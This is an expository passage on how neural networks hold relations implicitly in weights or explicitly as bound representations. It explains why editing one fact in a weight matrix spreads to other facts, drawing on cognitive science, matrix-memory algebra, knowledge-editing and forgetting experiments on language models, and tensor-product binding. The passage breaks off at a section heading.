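# Implicit and explicit relational representations in neural networks, and why relations stored in weights resist deliberate change

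## What makes a relation implicit or explicit in a neural network

An artificial neural network is a program that transforms numbers by passing them through layers of simple connected units. Its weights are the strengths of the connections; training sets them, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the temporary values that the units take while the network processes one input. Much of what such networks learn is relational, such as that Paris is the capital of France, that an elephant is larger than a mouse, or that one object on a screen is to the left of another. A network can hold a relation in its weights alone, so that it takes in one item and produces the related item. Cognitive scientists call that an implicit representation of the relation. The representation is explicit when the network forms a state that stands for the relation itself and can attach that state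 to particular items and detach it again. The difference affects whether anyone can change a single relation on purpose, and how far relational knowledge carries over to new material.

### Relations, roles and fillers

In mathematics, a relation is a set of ordered tuples. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, define an n-place relation as a subset of the Cartesian product $S_1 \times S_2 \times \dots \times S_n$, the set of all tuples formed by taking one member from each of n sets. For example, "capital of" is the subset of country–city pairs in which the city is the country's capital. Order matters, so (elephant, mouse) belongs to "larger than" but (mouse, elephant) does not. A pair alone does not identify its relation, since the same pair can belong to several. Halford, Wilson and Phillips, in *Relational knowledge* (2010), list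 (elephant, mouse) under both "larger" and "afraid of". A full representation therefore needs both the tuples and a symbol or other marker, bound to them, of what makes a tuple belong.

Each place in a relation is a role, and the item in that place is its filler. In larger-than, the roles are the larger thing and the smaller thing, which could be filled by an elephant and a mouse. Language model researchers usually write an instance of a relation as a fact triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). Doumas, Puebla and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Relation Learning and Cross-Domain Generalization*, compare a relation to a table in a database. The columns are the roles, each row is one instance, and the cells hold the fillers.

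A transformer, the design behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part computes how much the vector at one position should draw on the vectors at earlier positions, and adds a blend of information from them. The feed-forward part handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result back to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Given "The capital of France is", that vector has to give "Paris" a high probability. The matrices are weights. The vectors and the proportions in which attention blends them are activations, because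 the model computes them afresh for every text. The design reserves no place for "capital of", so only experiments can show whether a trained model holds that relation in its matrices, in a vector, or in some mixture.

### One relation, held in two ways

In the video game Breakout, the player slides a paddle sideways to hit a ball. Suppose a network has learned to move the paddle to the right whenever left-of(paddle, ball) holds. Its weights may map screen positions to moves without any unit or pattern that stands for left-of. If so, the network's behaviour depends on the relation, but the network represents it only implicitly.

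Doumas and colleagues, who argue for explicit representations, grant that a relation in a weight matrix has the advantage of acting directly on what the network does. If $x$ is the vector for France and the matrix $W$ encodes "capital of", then computing $Wx$ yields something close to the vector for Paris, with no further step needed to determine how the relation is used. A system with explicit relations needs that extra step. In their own model, Doumas and colleagues used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to settle which of the known relations should guide play.

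A network could represent left-of with separate units for specific positions, such as one that responds only when the paddle is at horizontal position 10 and the ball at 11, and another that responds when they are at 12 and 15. Whatever the network learned about one case would then not carry over to the other. A unit that responds whenever anything is to the left of anything else, wherever the two are, is more useful. It captures the meaning of left-of, which Doumas and colleagues call its content. But a player who knows only that something is left of something else cannot tell which way to move. The network must also record which item fills which role, because left-of(paddle, ball) and left-of(ball, paddle) require opposite moves.

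Their test of explicitness has two parts. A representation must encode the meaning of the relation, and its format must let the network bind the relation to its arguments (their word for fillers) without altering the representation of either. Binding is a temporary, reversible link that records which filler occupies which role. The same units for left-of, paddle and ball must serve in both left-of(paddle, ball) and left-of(ball, paddle), while the links between them change. A network with one pattern for "paddle left of ball" and an unrelated pattern for the reverse could distinguish the two situations but would still fail the test. Halford and colleagues (1998) also rule out such unrelated patterns by requiring that the symbol and its arguments keep their identity rather than fuse into a whole with unidentifiable parts.

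Doumas and colleagues use the timing of unit firing to signal bindings, but their test allows any mechanism in which the binding signal can vary independently of the activations it links. They hold to this demanding standard because they think human reasoning meets it. Their unfavourable comparison with deep networks is based on systems that existed by early 2022, so it does not show what language models trained since then contain.

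### Where the worry about modification comes from

Doubts about changing knowledge stored in weights predate language models and began with observations of children. The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith noticed that children who have mastered a task keep working at it. She proposed that they recode what they know into forms they can inspect and rearrange, a process she called representational redescription. Brook (1998), in *Cascade-Correlation as a Model of Representational Redescription*, repeats her example of learning a piece of music. A player who has just mastered the piece can perform it from beginning to end, perhaps louder or softer, but can do little else with it. Later, the player can start in the middle, shift the emphasis, or improvise.

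McClelland (2021), in *Representational Redescription*, recounts Karmiloff-Smith's evidence from children learning French. A child at first produces the right article for an object without understanding the system behind it. The child may then begin to over-mark, saying "un de mouchoir" for "one handkerchief" to distinguish it from "un mouchoir", "a handkerchief". Later the extra marking disappears. The child's speech now sounds as it did at the start, but on Karmiloff-Smith's account it rests on different representations, which the child can use to plan how to refer to things across a whole conversation. She also held that success drives the process, with children redescribing what already works.

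In *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993), Karmiloff-Smith and the philosopher Andy Clark applied this account to connectionist models, which are neural networks used as models of the mind. In the passage that McClelland quotes, implicit representation is "the endpoint of learning in a connectionist network", whereas for people it is where redescription starts. In *Learning and Labeling* (1993), a commentary on the paper, Dennett picks out the sentence that matters most for modification. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith saw benefits in weaving everything known about a domain into one structure, but thought this made it "practically impossible" to operate on the parts independently. They describe such knowledge as being in the system but not yet knowledge "to the system".

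Another commentary, Abrahamsen's *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets* (1993), explains most clearly why networks are like this. Any procedure merges knowledge with the process of using it, so running the procedure is the only way to get at the knowledge. A network that spreads each item over many units also merges the items with one another. Abrahamsen attributes networks' ability to generalise and survive damage to this merging of items, so undoing it to make the knowledge accessible could weaken those abilities.

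Clark and Karmiloff-Smith complained that a network cannot access its own knowledge and that this knowledge is interwoven in its weights. The first problem concerns the network, but an engineer who can read and overwrite every weight does not need the network to have that access. The second affects both, because changing a weight changes every piece of knowledge that depends on it.

McClelland's verdict is significant because the criticism was aimed at his own work. At a conference in Oxford in 1987, he presented a network that learned to judge which side of a balance scale would go down. Like children, it first considered only the number of weights on each side, and later also their distance from the pivot. Karmiloff-Smith told him afterwards that he had addressed the implicit part of the problem but missed the redescription. More than thirty years later, he considered the criticism that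 a standard network has no explicit representation of what it knows and cannot operate on that knowledge, and wrote that it "seems correct". He wrote this in a volume in her honour, where one expects generosity, but he limited the concession to standard networks and pointed to newer designs in which a pattern of activation specifies the weights of another network.

Other readers doubted that flexible behaviour requires a new kind of representation. Abrahamsen imagined a child, Paloma, who draws people by a fixed routine and one day, when an experimenter asks for "a man that does not exist", leaves out a leg. On the redescription account, Paloma can do this because she has formed a new, explicit version of the routine. Abrahamsen's simpler explanation was that Paloma already had a concept of a leg and gained a general process that uses existing concepts to find where an old routine divides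 into parts. Carassa and Tirassa likewise argue that Karmiloff-Smith's model is about how a system uses knowledge, although it appears to be about how the system represents that knowledge.

Evidence from children's drawings fits more than one of these accounts. *What changes in children's drawing procedures?* (Phillips, Halford and Wilson, 1998) reports that young children can change an element's size or shape and add or drop elements at the end of the sequence. Older children can also insert and delete elements in the middle and change an element's position or orientation. Phillips and colleagues attribute this order to working memory, because the later changes require a child to process a relation with three places at once, which is beyond a young child's capacity. A learner may therefore fail to modify a procedure for reasons unrelated to how it is stored. Inferring that a child represents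 something explicitly because the child can change it is unsafe, and there is no obvious reason to trust that inference more for networks.

### What counts as a deliberate modification

Deliberate modification means changing one chosen relation or fact, along with the consequences that follow from it, without causing unrelated changes. Suppose an engineer wants a network to treat Lyon as the capital of France. The change is incomplete if the network names Lyon but still places the French capital on the Seine, and too broad if the network also names Lyon as the capital of Belgium. Ordinary retraining on new examples can fail in both ways, because it adjusts whichever weights reduce the error on those examples and has no step that confines the effect to one relation.

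Changing what a network knows can mean changing a fact, a relation or an entity, and the database table helps distinguish them. A fact is one row. When (France, capital, Paris) becomes (France, capital, Lyon), every other country keeps its capital. A relation is the whole table, together with the rule for which rows belong in it. Redefining "capital" as a country's largest city would change many rows at once (Australia's entry would go from Canberra to Sydney) but leave others, including France's, unchanged. An entity is an item that appears in many tables. If France split into two countries, its capital, population and neighbours would all need revision, but "capital of" and "neighbour of" would keep their meanings.

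Success with one of these targets is weak evidence about the others. A method can change a single fact without locating the relation it belongs to. Even if someone could cleanly redefine "capital" in a network, the network's knowledge of France might still be spread over thousands of separate associations.

### Degrees of explicitness

So far the distinction has looked like a pair of boxes, and some authors do treat it that way. Halford, Andrews and colleagues (2012), in *Computational models of relational processes in cognitive development*, propose that implicit and explicit knowledge correspond to associations and relations. But a representation can be explicit in one respect and not in another. Dienes and Perner, in *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge* (1999), describe several such respects and arrange them in a partial hierarchy, in which explicit knowledge of a higher aspect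 requires explicit knowledge of the lower ones. For relations in networks, four questions do most of the sorting:

- Can the relation be read out?
- Can the system reuse it with new fillers?
- Can it be an argument of another relation?
- Can someone alter it alone?

Reading out a relation includes answering questions in directions that were not trained. Someone who holds larger(horse, dog) explicitly can say what is larger than a dog, what a horse is larger than, and how the two are related. Halford, Wilson and Phillips, in *Relational processing in higher cognition*, state the general requirement that any n−1 components of an n-place relation should retrieve the missing one. Halford and colleagues (2010) describe a trained network, the Semantic Cognition model, that does not meet this requirement. It has input units for items such as "robin" and separate input units for relations such as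 "ISA" (is a), and from "robin ISA" it produces "bird". It cannot take "ISA bird" as input and produce "robin", so access runs in only one direction even though the network has a unit for the relation.

The same network does better with new fillers. After learning that a sparrow is a bird, it generalises that a sparrow can fly. It is debatable whether the network is reusing a relation or relying on the sparrow's similarity to other birds. Doumas and colleagues set a harder requirement, that a player with an explicit representation of left-of should adapt quickly if a net and a bunny suddenly replaced the paddle and the ball.

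People often use relations as arguments of other relations. Halford and colleagues (2012) give the sentence "Mary believes that Ken resents that Jim gave Mary a ticket", in which the giving is something Ken resents, and the resenting is something Mary believes. A bare association cannot be used this way, because the link from cup to saucer only leads from one item to the other. By contrast, stands-upon(cup, saucer) is a unit that another relation can take as an argument. A relation that exists only as a weight matrix has the same limitation as a bare association. Layers take activations as input, so some process must turn the relation into an activation pattern before another relation can apply to it.

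The hardest of the four criteria to satisfy is that someone can alter one relation without altering others. A small example from Halford, Phillips and Wilson, in *Corresponding Levels of Structural Complexity in Cognitive Processes and Neural Nets*, illustrates the difficulty. A network with one internal layer learns to respond "left" to a black triangle or a white square, and "right" to a black square or a white triangle. The experimenter then replaces "left" with "up" and "right" with "down". Because the network has grouped the four figures into two internal states, only the two links from those states to the responses need to change, and once it has relearned one case from each group, the other two can follow. But if the experimenter wanted "up" for the black triangle and still "left" for the white square, changing the link would change both responses for as long as the two figures shared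 an internal state.

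## How one set of weights stores many relations, and why a change spreads

In the example with black and white shapes, two figures shared a link, so they had to change together. In a full weight matrix, every fact shares weights with every other, and fairly simple algebra shows how much changing one fact affects the others.

### A memory made of one matrix

Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, worked out how one matrix can hold many associations. Each association pairs a key, the input vector that addresses it, with a value, the output vector that the matrix should return. To store a pair, the memory multiplies each component of the value by each component of the key and adds the products to the matrix. If $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the i-th key and value, the result is

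$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$$

and presenting the key $k_j$ returns

$$W k_j = (k_j \cdot k_j)\,v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\,v_i .$$

For keys of length 1, the dot product $k_i \cdot k_j$ measures their overlap. It is 1 for identical keys and 0 for keys at right angles. When all the keys are at right angles to each other, the second term is zero and recall is perfect. Otherwise the output contains traces of the other values, which Kohonen called crosstalk.

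No weight is reserved for a single association, which makes the memory robust. Kohonen calculated that for a single stored pattern of plus and minus ones, using a random sample of 100 matrix elements for each component of the value limits the noise in recall to about 10%, however long the key is.

The drawback appears when someone wants to change one association. Suppose the output at $k$ has to change by a vector $d$. The plainest edit adds $d k^{\top}$ to the matrix, which changes the output at any other key $q$ by

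$$(d k^{\top})\,q = (k \cdot q)\,d .$$

So the other association moves in the same direction as the edited one, in proportion to the overlap of their keys, a side effect called interference.

### Four facts about two countries

Let France, Italy, capital and language be four vectors of length 1, at right angles to one another. The key for a fact is its entity plus its relation, divided by √2 to keep the length at 1, so the key for France's capital is (France + capital)/√2. That key has an overlap of 0.5 with the key for France's language, because they share an entity, and 0.5 with the key for Italy's capital, because they share a relation. Its overlap with the key for Italy's language is 0, because they share neither.

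The values Paris, French, Rome and Italian are also vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. For the query "France's capital", the matrix returns Paris + ½ French + ½ Rome. A language model does not need this to match Paris exactly. *Optimizing Large Language Models with Chained LMOs* (2026) states the usual criterion, which counts recall as correct when the right value scores higher than every other. Here Paris scores 1, French and Rome score ½ each, and Italian scores 0.

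Now an engineer uses the plain edit to make Lyon the capital of France, so $d$ is Lyon − Paris. The output for Italy's capital changes from Rome + ½ Paris + ½ Italian to Rome + ½ Lyon + ½ Italian. In the output for France's language, ½ Lyon also replaces ½ Paris, while the output for Italy's language does not change.

This edit changes only the intended answer, but the disturbances from several edits add up. If the engineer made Lyon the capital of three countries other than Italy, the output for Italy's capital would contain 1.5 parts Lyon to one part Rome. The answer would therefore be Lyon, even though Rome's contribution had not changed.

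### Why no edit changes one fact alone

A cleverer edit cannot avoid the spread, because the four keys are linearly dependent. Writing F, I, c and l for the two countries and the two relations,

$$k_{Fc} + k_{Il} = k_{Fl} + k_{Ic},$$

since both sides equal (F + I + c + l)/√2. Any change $\Delta W$ to the matrix must respect this equation, so

$$\Delta W k_{Fc} = \Delta W k_{Fl} + \Delta W k_{Ic} - \Delta W k_{Il} .$$

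If the last three facts stay exactly as they are, every term on the right is zero, so the left side is also zero and the first fact cannot change. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought it "practically impossible" to operate on interwoven knowledge piece by piece, and in this memory it is strictly impossible to change the first fact alone.

The same equation means that the matrix could not have stored the original four facts exactly, since that would require Paris + Italian to equal French + Rome. Kohonen and Matti Ruohonen proved the general rule in *Representation of Associated Data by Matrix Operators* (1973). One matrix can recall any values perfectly if the keys are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Otherwise, it can generally only minimize the total squared error. Longer vectors do not help with keys built this way, because the keys for 10,000 facts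 (50 relations for each of 200 countries) would still span only 249 dimensions.

Answers can be right without the outputs being exact, and the Lyon edit did leave all four answers right. But for some sets of facts, no single matrix can give all the right answers. Suppose one answer is correct for the first and fourth keys and another for the second and third, as with "left" and "right" in the example with black and white shapes. The first answer's lead over the second would have to be positive at the first and fourth keys and negative at the second and third. This is impossible because the equation requires the leads at the first and fourth keys to have the same sum as the leads at the second and third.

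### Choosing where the disturbance falls

An editor who cannot eliminate the disturbance can still minimise it. Let $C$ be the second-moment matrix of the keys to protect, meaning the average of $p p^{\top}$ over those keys $p$. Among the edits that make the output at $k$ exactly $v$, this one causes the smallest total squared change at the protected keys:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top} C^{-1} k}$$

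The factor $v - Wk$ is the change wanted at $k$. Multiplying $k$ by $C^{-1}$ turns the update away from directions in which protected keys are common, and the denominator scales it so that the new value comes out in full. (In the example, the three protected keys do not fill four dimensions, so $C$ has no inverse. Adding a tiny constant along its diagonal solves that.)

The table shows how much each of the four outputs changes, as a multiple of Lyon − Paris, under the plain edit, the least-squares edit and two edits that leave chosen facts unchanged.

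| Fact | Plain edit | Least-squares edit | Italy's capital shielded | Both Italian facts shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, capital | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| France, language | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Italy, capital | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Italy, language | 0 | −1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

The least-squares edit lowers the total squared disturbance from 1/2 to 1/3, but it disturbs Italy's language, which the plain edit did not. Keeping both Italian facts fixed puts the entire change on France's language, where French and Lyon end up tied.

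Shielding also makes the update larger. To protect one key $p$ that overlaps with $k$ by $c$, the editor writes only along $k - cp$, the part of $k$ at right angles to $p$. *Variational Linear Attention* (2026) derives the same direction for a memory that a model updates while reading. Because $k - cp$ has length $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, the update must grow by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$ to produce the same change at $k$. The factor is 1.15 at an overlap of 0.5, 2.29 at 0.9 and about 7 at 0.99. A larger update can do more damage at any unprotected key. This risk matters for the editing methods and protective projections that build on this formula.

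### The same overlap carries learning to new items

The equation that blocks a clean edit can also supply an answer that nobody taught. Once a matrix has the right outputs for three of the four keys, its output for the fourth is fixed:

$$W k_{Il} = W k_{Fl} + W k_{Ic} - W k_{Fc} .$$

Suppose each value is also a sum, with one part for the country and one for the kind of answer. The French parts then cancel, as do the capital parts, leaving the Italian part plus the language part. This is the correct answer for Italy's language, even though that fact was never stored in the matrix. But this works only while the facts are regular. Making Lyon the capital of France introduces an exception, which a memory that derives the fourth fact from the other three cannot store.

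*Constituent similarity and systematicity* (Phillips, 2000) describes the same trade-off in networks that learn to answer questions such as what colour John painted the chair. If earlier training has given all the colours similar internal vectors, training on some of them also trains the weights used for the rest. But if someone then uses "mango" as a colour and its vector lies among those of the fruits, the relevant weights are untrained and the network cannot be expected to answer, though people do so easily. *Are feedforward and recurrent networks systematic?*, also by Phillips, considers a feedforward network with a separate unit for each word in each position. If this network has seen "Mary" only as a subject, it has learned nothing about "Mary" as an object.

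Keys at right angles would confine each edit to its own fact, but they would also stop what the model learns about one fact from spreading to others. That spread can be useful in editing too. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) finds that strong overlap between an edited fact and its neighbour can carry a wanted update to the neighbour when the two are compatible, but creates a conflict when they need to change in different ways.

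### What the single matrix leaves out

Real models have far more than four dimensions, and random vectors in high dimensions are nearly at right angles. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.016. But these small overlaps add up, and once the number of stored items approaches the number of dimensions, the crosstalk is about as strong as the signal. *Hybrid Associative Memories* (2026) gives the same limit for linear memories, whose recall degrades rapidly beyond a number of items on the order of the key's dimension. A trained model's keys are also not random, since related items tend to get similar vectors.

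The nonlinear step matters more. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a feed-forward layer as computing $\sum_i \phi(x \cdot k_i)\,v_i$, leaving aside constant terms. The keys $k_i$ come from the first matrix and the values $v_i$ from the second, and the nonlinear function $\phi$ determines how strongly each match counts. If $\phi$ passes on only the part of a match above 0.5, a unit tuned to (France + capital)/√2 responds to that fact and none of the other three, so the impossibility proof no longer applies.

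*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a wide enough nonlinear layer can recall every fact correctly from the sum of a subject vector and a relation vector, but the construction uses three units for every possible pairing of subject and answer. Trained transformers use fewer units. Their keys are dense and overlapping, according to *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), so recall mixes in values from other memories. A sharper nonlinearity reduces this mixing.

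A language model also has many layers, and researchers have not settled which of them hold the facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) switched off parts of several models and found that those based on Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba, rely mainly on early attention layers to recall facts. *LSTMem* (2026) wrote the same facts into the shallow, middle or deep third of the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-2B. Writing to deeper layers improved recall of the new facts but did more damage to existing ones.

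### Testing the account on language models

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) test this most directly in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They treat a subject's internal vector as the key and the answer's output vector as the value, and derive that training on one fact shifts the scores for another subject in proportion to the overlap of the two subjects' keys. A model that learns that the invented city "Bergadena" is in Greece should therefore become slightly more likely to place Milan there too.

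To check this, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the countries of 10,000 invented places at a time. Some names recombined pieces of real ones (Bergadena comes from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Two further sets used recombined names with one or two pieces swapped for identifier pieces. Before training, they measured how similar the model's vectors for these names were to its vectors for real cities. Afterwards, they measured how far accuracy had fallen on facts the model had already learned and that were left out of this training.

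| Kind of invented name | Mean cosine similarity to real cities | Loss on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The order comes out as predicted, and it was visible before any training. The loss is not proportional to overlap, since an overlap about 1.6 times as large goes with nearly five times the loss. This is consistent with the theory, in which the shift in scores is proportional to overlap but a fact counts as forgotten only when a rival answer overtakes the right one. The experiment therefore supports the ranking but not the exact law. The names also differ in more than overlap, and every invented fact uses the same relation, so the experiment tests interference between entities but not between relations.

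There is strong evidence that a shortage of storage space does not explain the losses. When Kaplan and colleagues raised the number of new facts to a million, the model lost 39 points if the facts used recombined names. It never lost more than 4 with random identifiers, although it learned just as many facts.

In the four-fact example, the vectors for France and Italy are arbitrary and the matrix stores all the facts. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) question this arrangement in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects and let the subjects' vectors change during training. Each subject's vector came to contain a blend of the answers to all the questions about it, and the feed-forward part learned only to pick out the answer for the relation in the question.

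For their best evidence, they froze the trained network, invented a new set of facts, and computed subject vectors that would encode them. The frozen feed-forward part then answered many questions about the new facts, which a lookup table of the old facts could not have done. They could also change a subject's answer for one relation by altering its internal vector, while the subject's other answers mostly stayed the same. In such a network, an editor could rewrite France's vector without changing Italy's.

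*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that learned vectors encode relationships even between entities that never appeared together in training.

It is less clear how much of this holds for full-sized language models. Ravfogel and colleagues fitted linear maps from subjects' internal vectors to answers in three pretrained models, using a benchmark drawn from Wikipedia and Wikidata. At the best layer, the maps found the right answer 53–55% of the time, against 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer. This shows that those vectors contain the answers, but not that the models use them in the same way as the small networks. The maps worked best on vectors from well into the network, not on the initial word vectors. If earlier layers add the facts to France's vector as they process the text,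 they use weights that also add facts to Italy's, so the problem of overlapping keys returns.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Over a long run of training, interference can destroy much of what a network could do before. This is called catastrophic forgetting. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) credits the first report of it to Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, who wrote about "catastrophic interference" in connectionist networks in 1989.

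Kaplan and colleagues show that learning new facts, rather than further training itself, causes a model to forget known ones. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not. Its accuracy on other known facts first rose to 93% as it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When they left the new facts out, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Training only the feed-forward weights caused almost as large a drop as training all the weights. Training only the attention weights prevented most of the drop, but the model then learned just 1% of the new facts. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that Qwen models recall facts mainly through attention, unless the weights that matter for recall differ from those that most easily store new facts.

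In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) attribute forgetting to shared weights and try to reduce the sharing. They replaced one feed-forward layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a table of a million memory slots, of which each token uses only a few. When a model without the table was trained on 1,000 new facts in the ordinary way, its score on a separate question-answering test fell by 89%. With LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices and leaves the originals frozen, the score fell by 71%. It fell by 11% when the model had the table and training updated only the slots that the new facts used heavily and ordinary text used rarely. Sparse storage alone did not prevent forgetting. Updating every slot the new facts used made the model forget again, because some of those slots were also used for general text.

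When a model stops giving a fact, the fact may still be in its weights, as Rome was in the toy matrix after the three Lyon edits. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites cases in which a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, restored abilities that had seemed lost.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, looked for such traces while measuring forgetting one fact at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts, one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets cold. After the last fact, the model could answer only 1% of questions about the first nineteen if the training for each fact had repeated a single statement, compared with 46% if it had used 24 varied examples per fact.

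Accuracy on the original facts depended on how O'Neill and colleagues trained the later ones. It was 8–9% after ten repetitive writes and 44–48% after ten varied writes, regardless of how the original fact was trained. Among the facts that the model could no longer use, the original statement typically kept 69% of the boost in probability that training had given it. About the same share of the wrong answers contained material from a later fact. This looks like the toy matrix, in which newer values outweigh an old one without erasing it, although O'Neill and colleagues caution that they did not show that the forgotten answers could be recovered.

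One result fits the overlap account less well. A penalty that pushed each new update towards right angles with the earlier ones cut the measured overlap between updates by more than half, but accuracy on the earlier facts rose only from 44.4% to 46.7%. The overlap was already below 0.01 before the penalty, so there was little to remove. The measure also compares updates rather than the keys of the facts, and an update can affect the answers to two questions with similar keys even if it overlaps with no other update.

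## Networks that represent a relation separately from its fillers

In the matrix memory, a fact's key was the sum of an entity vector and a relation vector. Two facts that shared an entity or a relation had overlapping keys, so editing one also changed the other. In the 1990s, cognitive scientists who wanted to explain human reasoning designed networks that combine the vectors by multiplication, or that represent them at different times. These networks are small enough that one can see what it takes to edit one fact without changing others, and what the drawbacks are.

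### Binding by multiplication

*Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* begins with a scheme that fails when a memory stores two instances of the same relation. Suppose the memory stores "John loves Mary" by attaching John to the role of lover and Mary to the role of loved, then adds "Tom loves Wendy" in the same way. The sum records that John and Tom love someone and that someone loves Mary and Wendy, but not who loves whom. A numbered tag on each instance would restore the pairing, but finding the person John loves could then require searching every tag.

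Halford, Wilson and Phillips instead bind the relation and both arguments into a single product. The tensor product of two vectors is a table that holds every component of one multiplied by every component of the other. Three vectors give a cube. The fact r(a, b) becomes $r \otimes a \otimes b$, whose cell at position (i, j, k) holds $r_i a_j b_k$, and the memory adds up the cubes for all its facts:

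$$T = \sum_n r_n \otimes a_n \otimes b_n$$

The system finds whom John loves by multiplying the cube by the vectors for "loves" and John and summing over their two axes. If all the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the result is exactly the vector for Mary. The system can use the same cube to answer "who loves Mary?" and "how is John related to Mary?", because any two of the three vectors can serve as the question. When several answers fit, the output is the sum of their vectors. The system can also test a whole statement by multiplying the stored facts by it, which gives a positive number for bark ⊗ dogs and zero for bark ⊗ cats.

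Halford and colleagues use these queries to solve the analogy "woman is to baby as mare is to what?" Their model, STAR, takes woman and baby as input and returns the sum of the relations it has stored between them: mother of, protects, feeds and larger than. It then takes that sum and mare as input and returns foal. The relation is the output of the first step and an input to the second, which is impossible when it exists only as a weight matrix.

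Halford, Wilson and Phillips wanted a network with all the properties they ascribe to relational knowledge. These include retrieval in every direction, relations between relations, and three operations from databases. Select picks rows from a table, project picks columns, and join combines two tables where they share an entry. If John is taller than Mary and Mary is taller than Tom, joining the table to itself at Mary gives the row (John, Mary, Tom), and dropping the middle column gives the inference that John is taller than Tom. Facts can also vary in strength. "Dogs are bigger than cats" might be multiplied by a little less than 1 when it is added to the cube, because some dogs, such as chihuahuas, are smaller than many cats.

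Halford and colleagues also list modifiability, citing Clark and Karmiloff-Smith. Their example is a cube that holds both addition and multiplication facts. With 3 and 5 as input, changing the relation symbol from "add" to "multiply" changes the output from 8 to 15 without any relearning. In the same way, a child who estimates a rectangle's area by adding length to breadth could switch to multiplying them. This flexibility comes from selecting between two stored relations without altering either. A deliberate modification, such as making Lyon the capital of France, has to change what the cube contains.

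### The capital of France again

A cube can hold the four facts about France and Italy. Its keys are now products, such as France ⊗ capital, and the overlap of two such keys is the product of the overlaps of their parts:

$$(a \otimes r)\cdot(b \otimes s) = (a \cdot b)(r \cdot s)$$

France's capital and France's language share an entity, which contributes 1, but their relations are at right angles and contribute 0. The overlap is therefore 0, and the same holds for every other pair. The four keys are linearly independent, so the equation that ruled out a clean edit no longer applies. The engineer subtracts the old fact and adds the new one:

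$$T' = T - \text{capital}\otimes\text{France}\otimes\text{Paris} + \text{capital}\otimes\text{France}\otimes\text{Lyon}$$

The answer for France's capital changes to exactly Lyon, and the other three answers do not change. Answers in the reverse direction change too, because they come from the same stored instance. The cube now returns France when queried for the country whose capital is Lyon, and nothing when queried for the country whose capital is Paris. A memory that maps only from countries to capitals would need a separate store for the reverse direction, and that store would need its own edit.

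Each relation is a slice of the cube, so the engineer could replace every fact about capitals without affecting facts about languages. Revising every fact about an entity such as France is less convenient. It requires changing slices along two axes, because France is a subject in "France's capital is Paris" and an object in "Italy's neighbour is France".

Subtraction would also remove a pair from Kohonen's matrix, but without multiplied keys the change could spread. Anyone editing the network must also know that the fact is stored and how strongly, because subtracting a fact that was never stored leaves a negative trace of it. Halford, Wilson and Phillips prevent this with a lower limit on each unit's activity, but their exact versions of the database operations assume that every item has a single unit of its own.

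Multiplied keys make the edit clean, but the memory can no longer infer a missing fact from the others. With added keys, three regular facts about France and Italy were enough to produce the fourth, but with multiplied keys, a cube that holds the other three facts returns a vector of zeros for Italy's language. It has to be taught every fact separately. Multiplied keys also need far more room. If 1,000 entities and 100 relations are all represented by vectors at right angles to each other, added keys fit into 1,100 dimensions and multiplied keys need 100,000. If the answers are also entities, represented in 1,000 dimensions, the memory needs 1.1 million cells with added keys and 100 million with multiplied keys.

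### When the vectors are similar

Learned vectors are rarely at right angles to each other. Suppose the vectors for France and Italy overlap by 0.6 and those for capital and language by 0.3, while entity vectors are still at right angles to relation vectors. The table shows how much each key then overlaps with the key for France's capital.

| Other fact | Added, right angles | Multiplied, right angles | Added, similar vectors | Multiplied, similar vectors |
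|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, language | 0.50 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Italy, capital | 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Italy, language | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.18 |

Interference has returned, and the Lyon edit now adds 0.6 parts of Lyon to the answer for Italy's capital. One more such edit, to a country equally close to Italy, would change that answer to Lyon. Multiplication still gives a smaller overlap than addition in every case, and it helps most where both the entity and the relation differ. Generalisation has also returned, because whatever the network learns about France's capital now affects its answer for Italy's.

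Unlike the added keys, these four keys remain linearly independent, so a careful editor can still change one fact without altering the others. The update must be about 1.3 times as large as the plain one, and that factor rises as the vectors become more alike.

### The size of the cube

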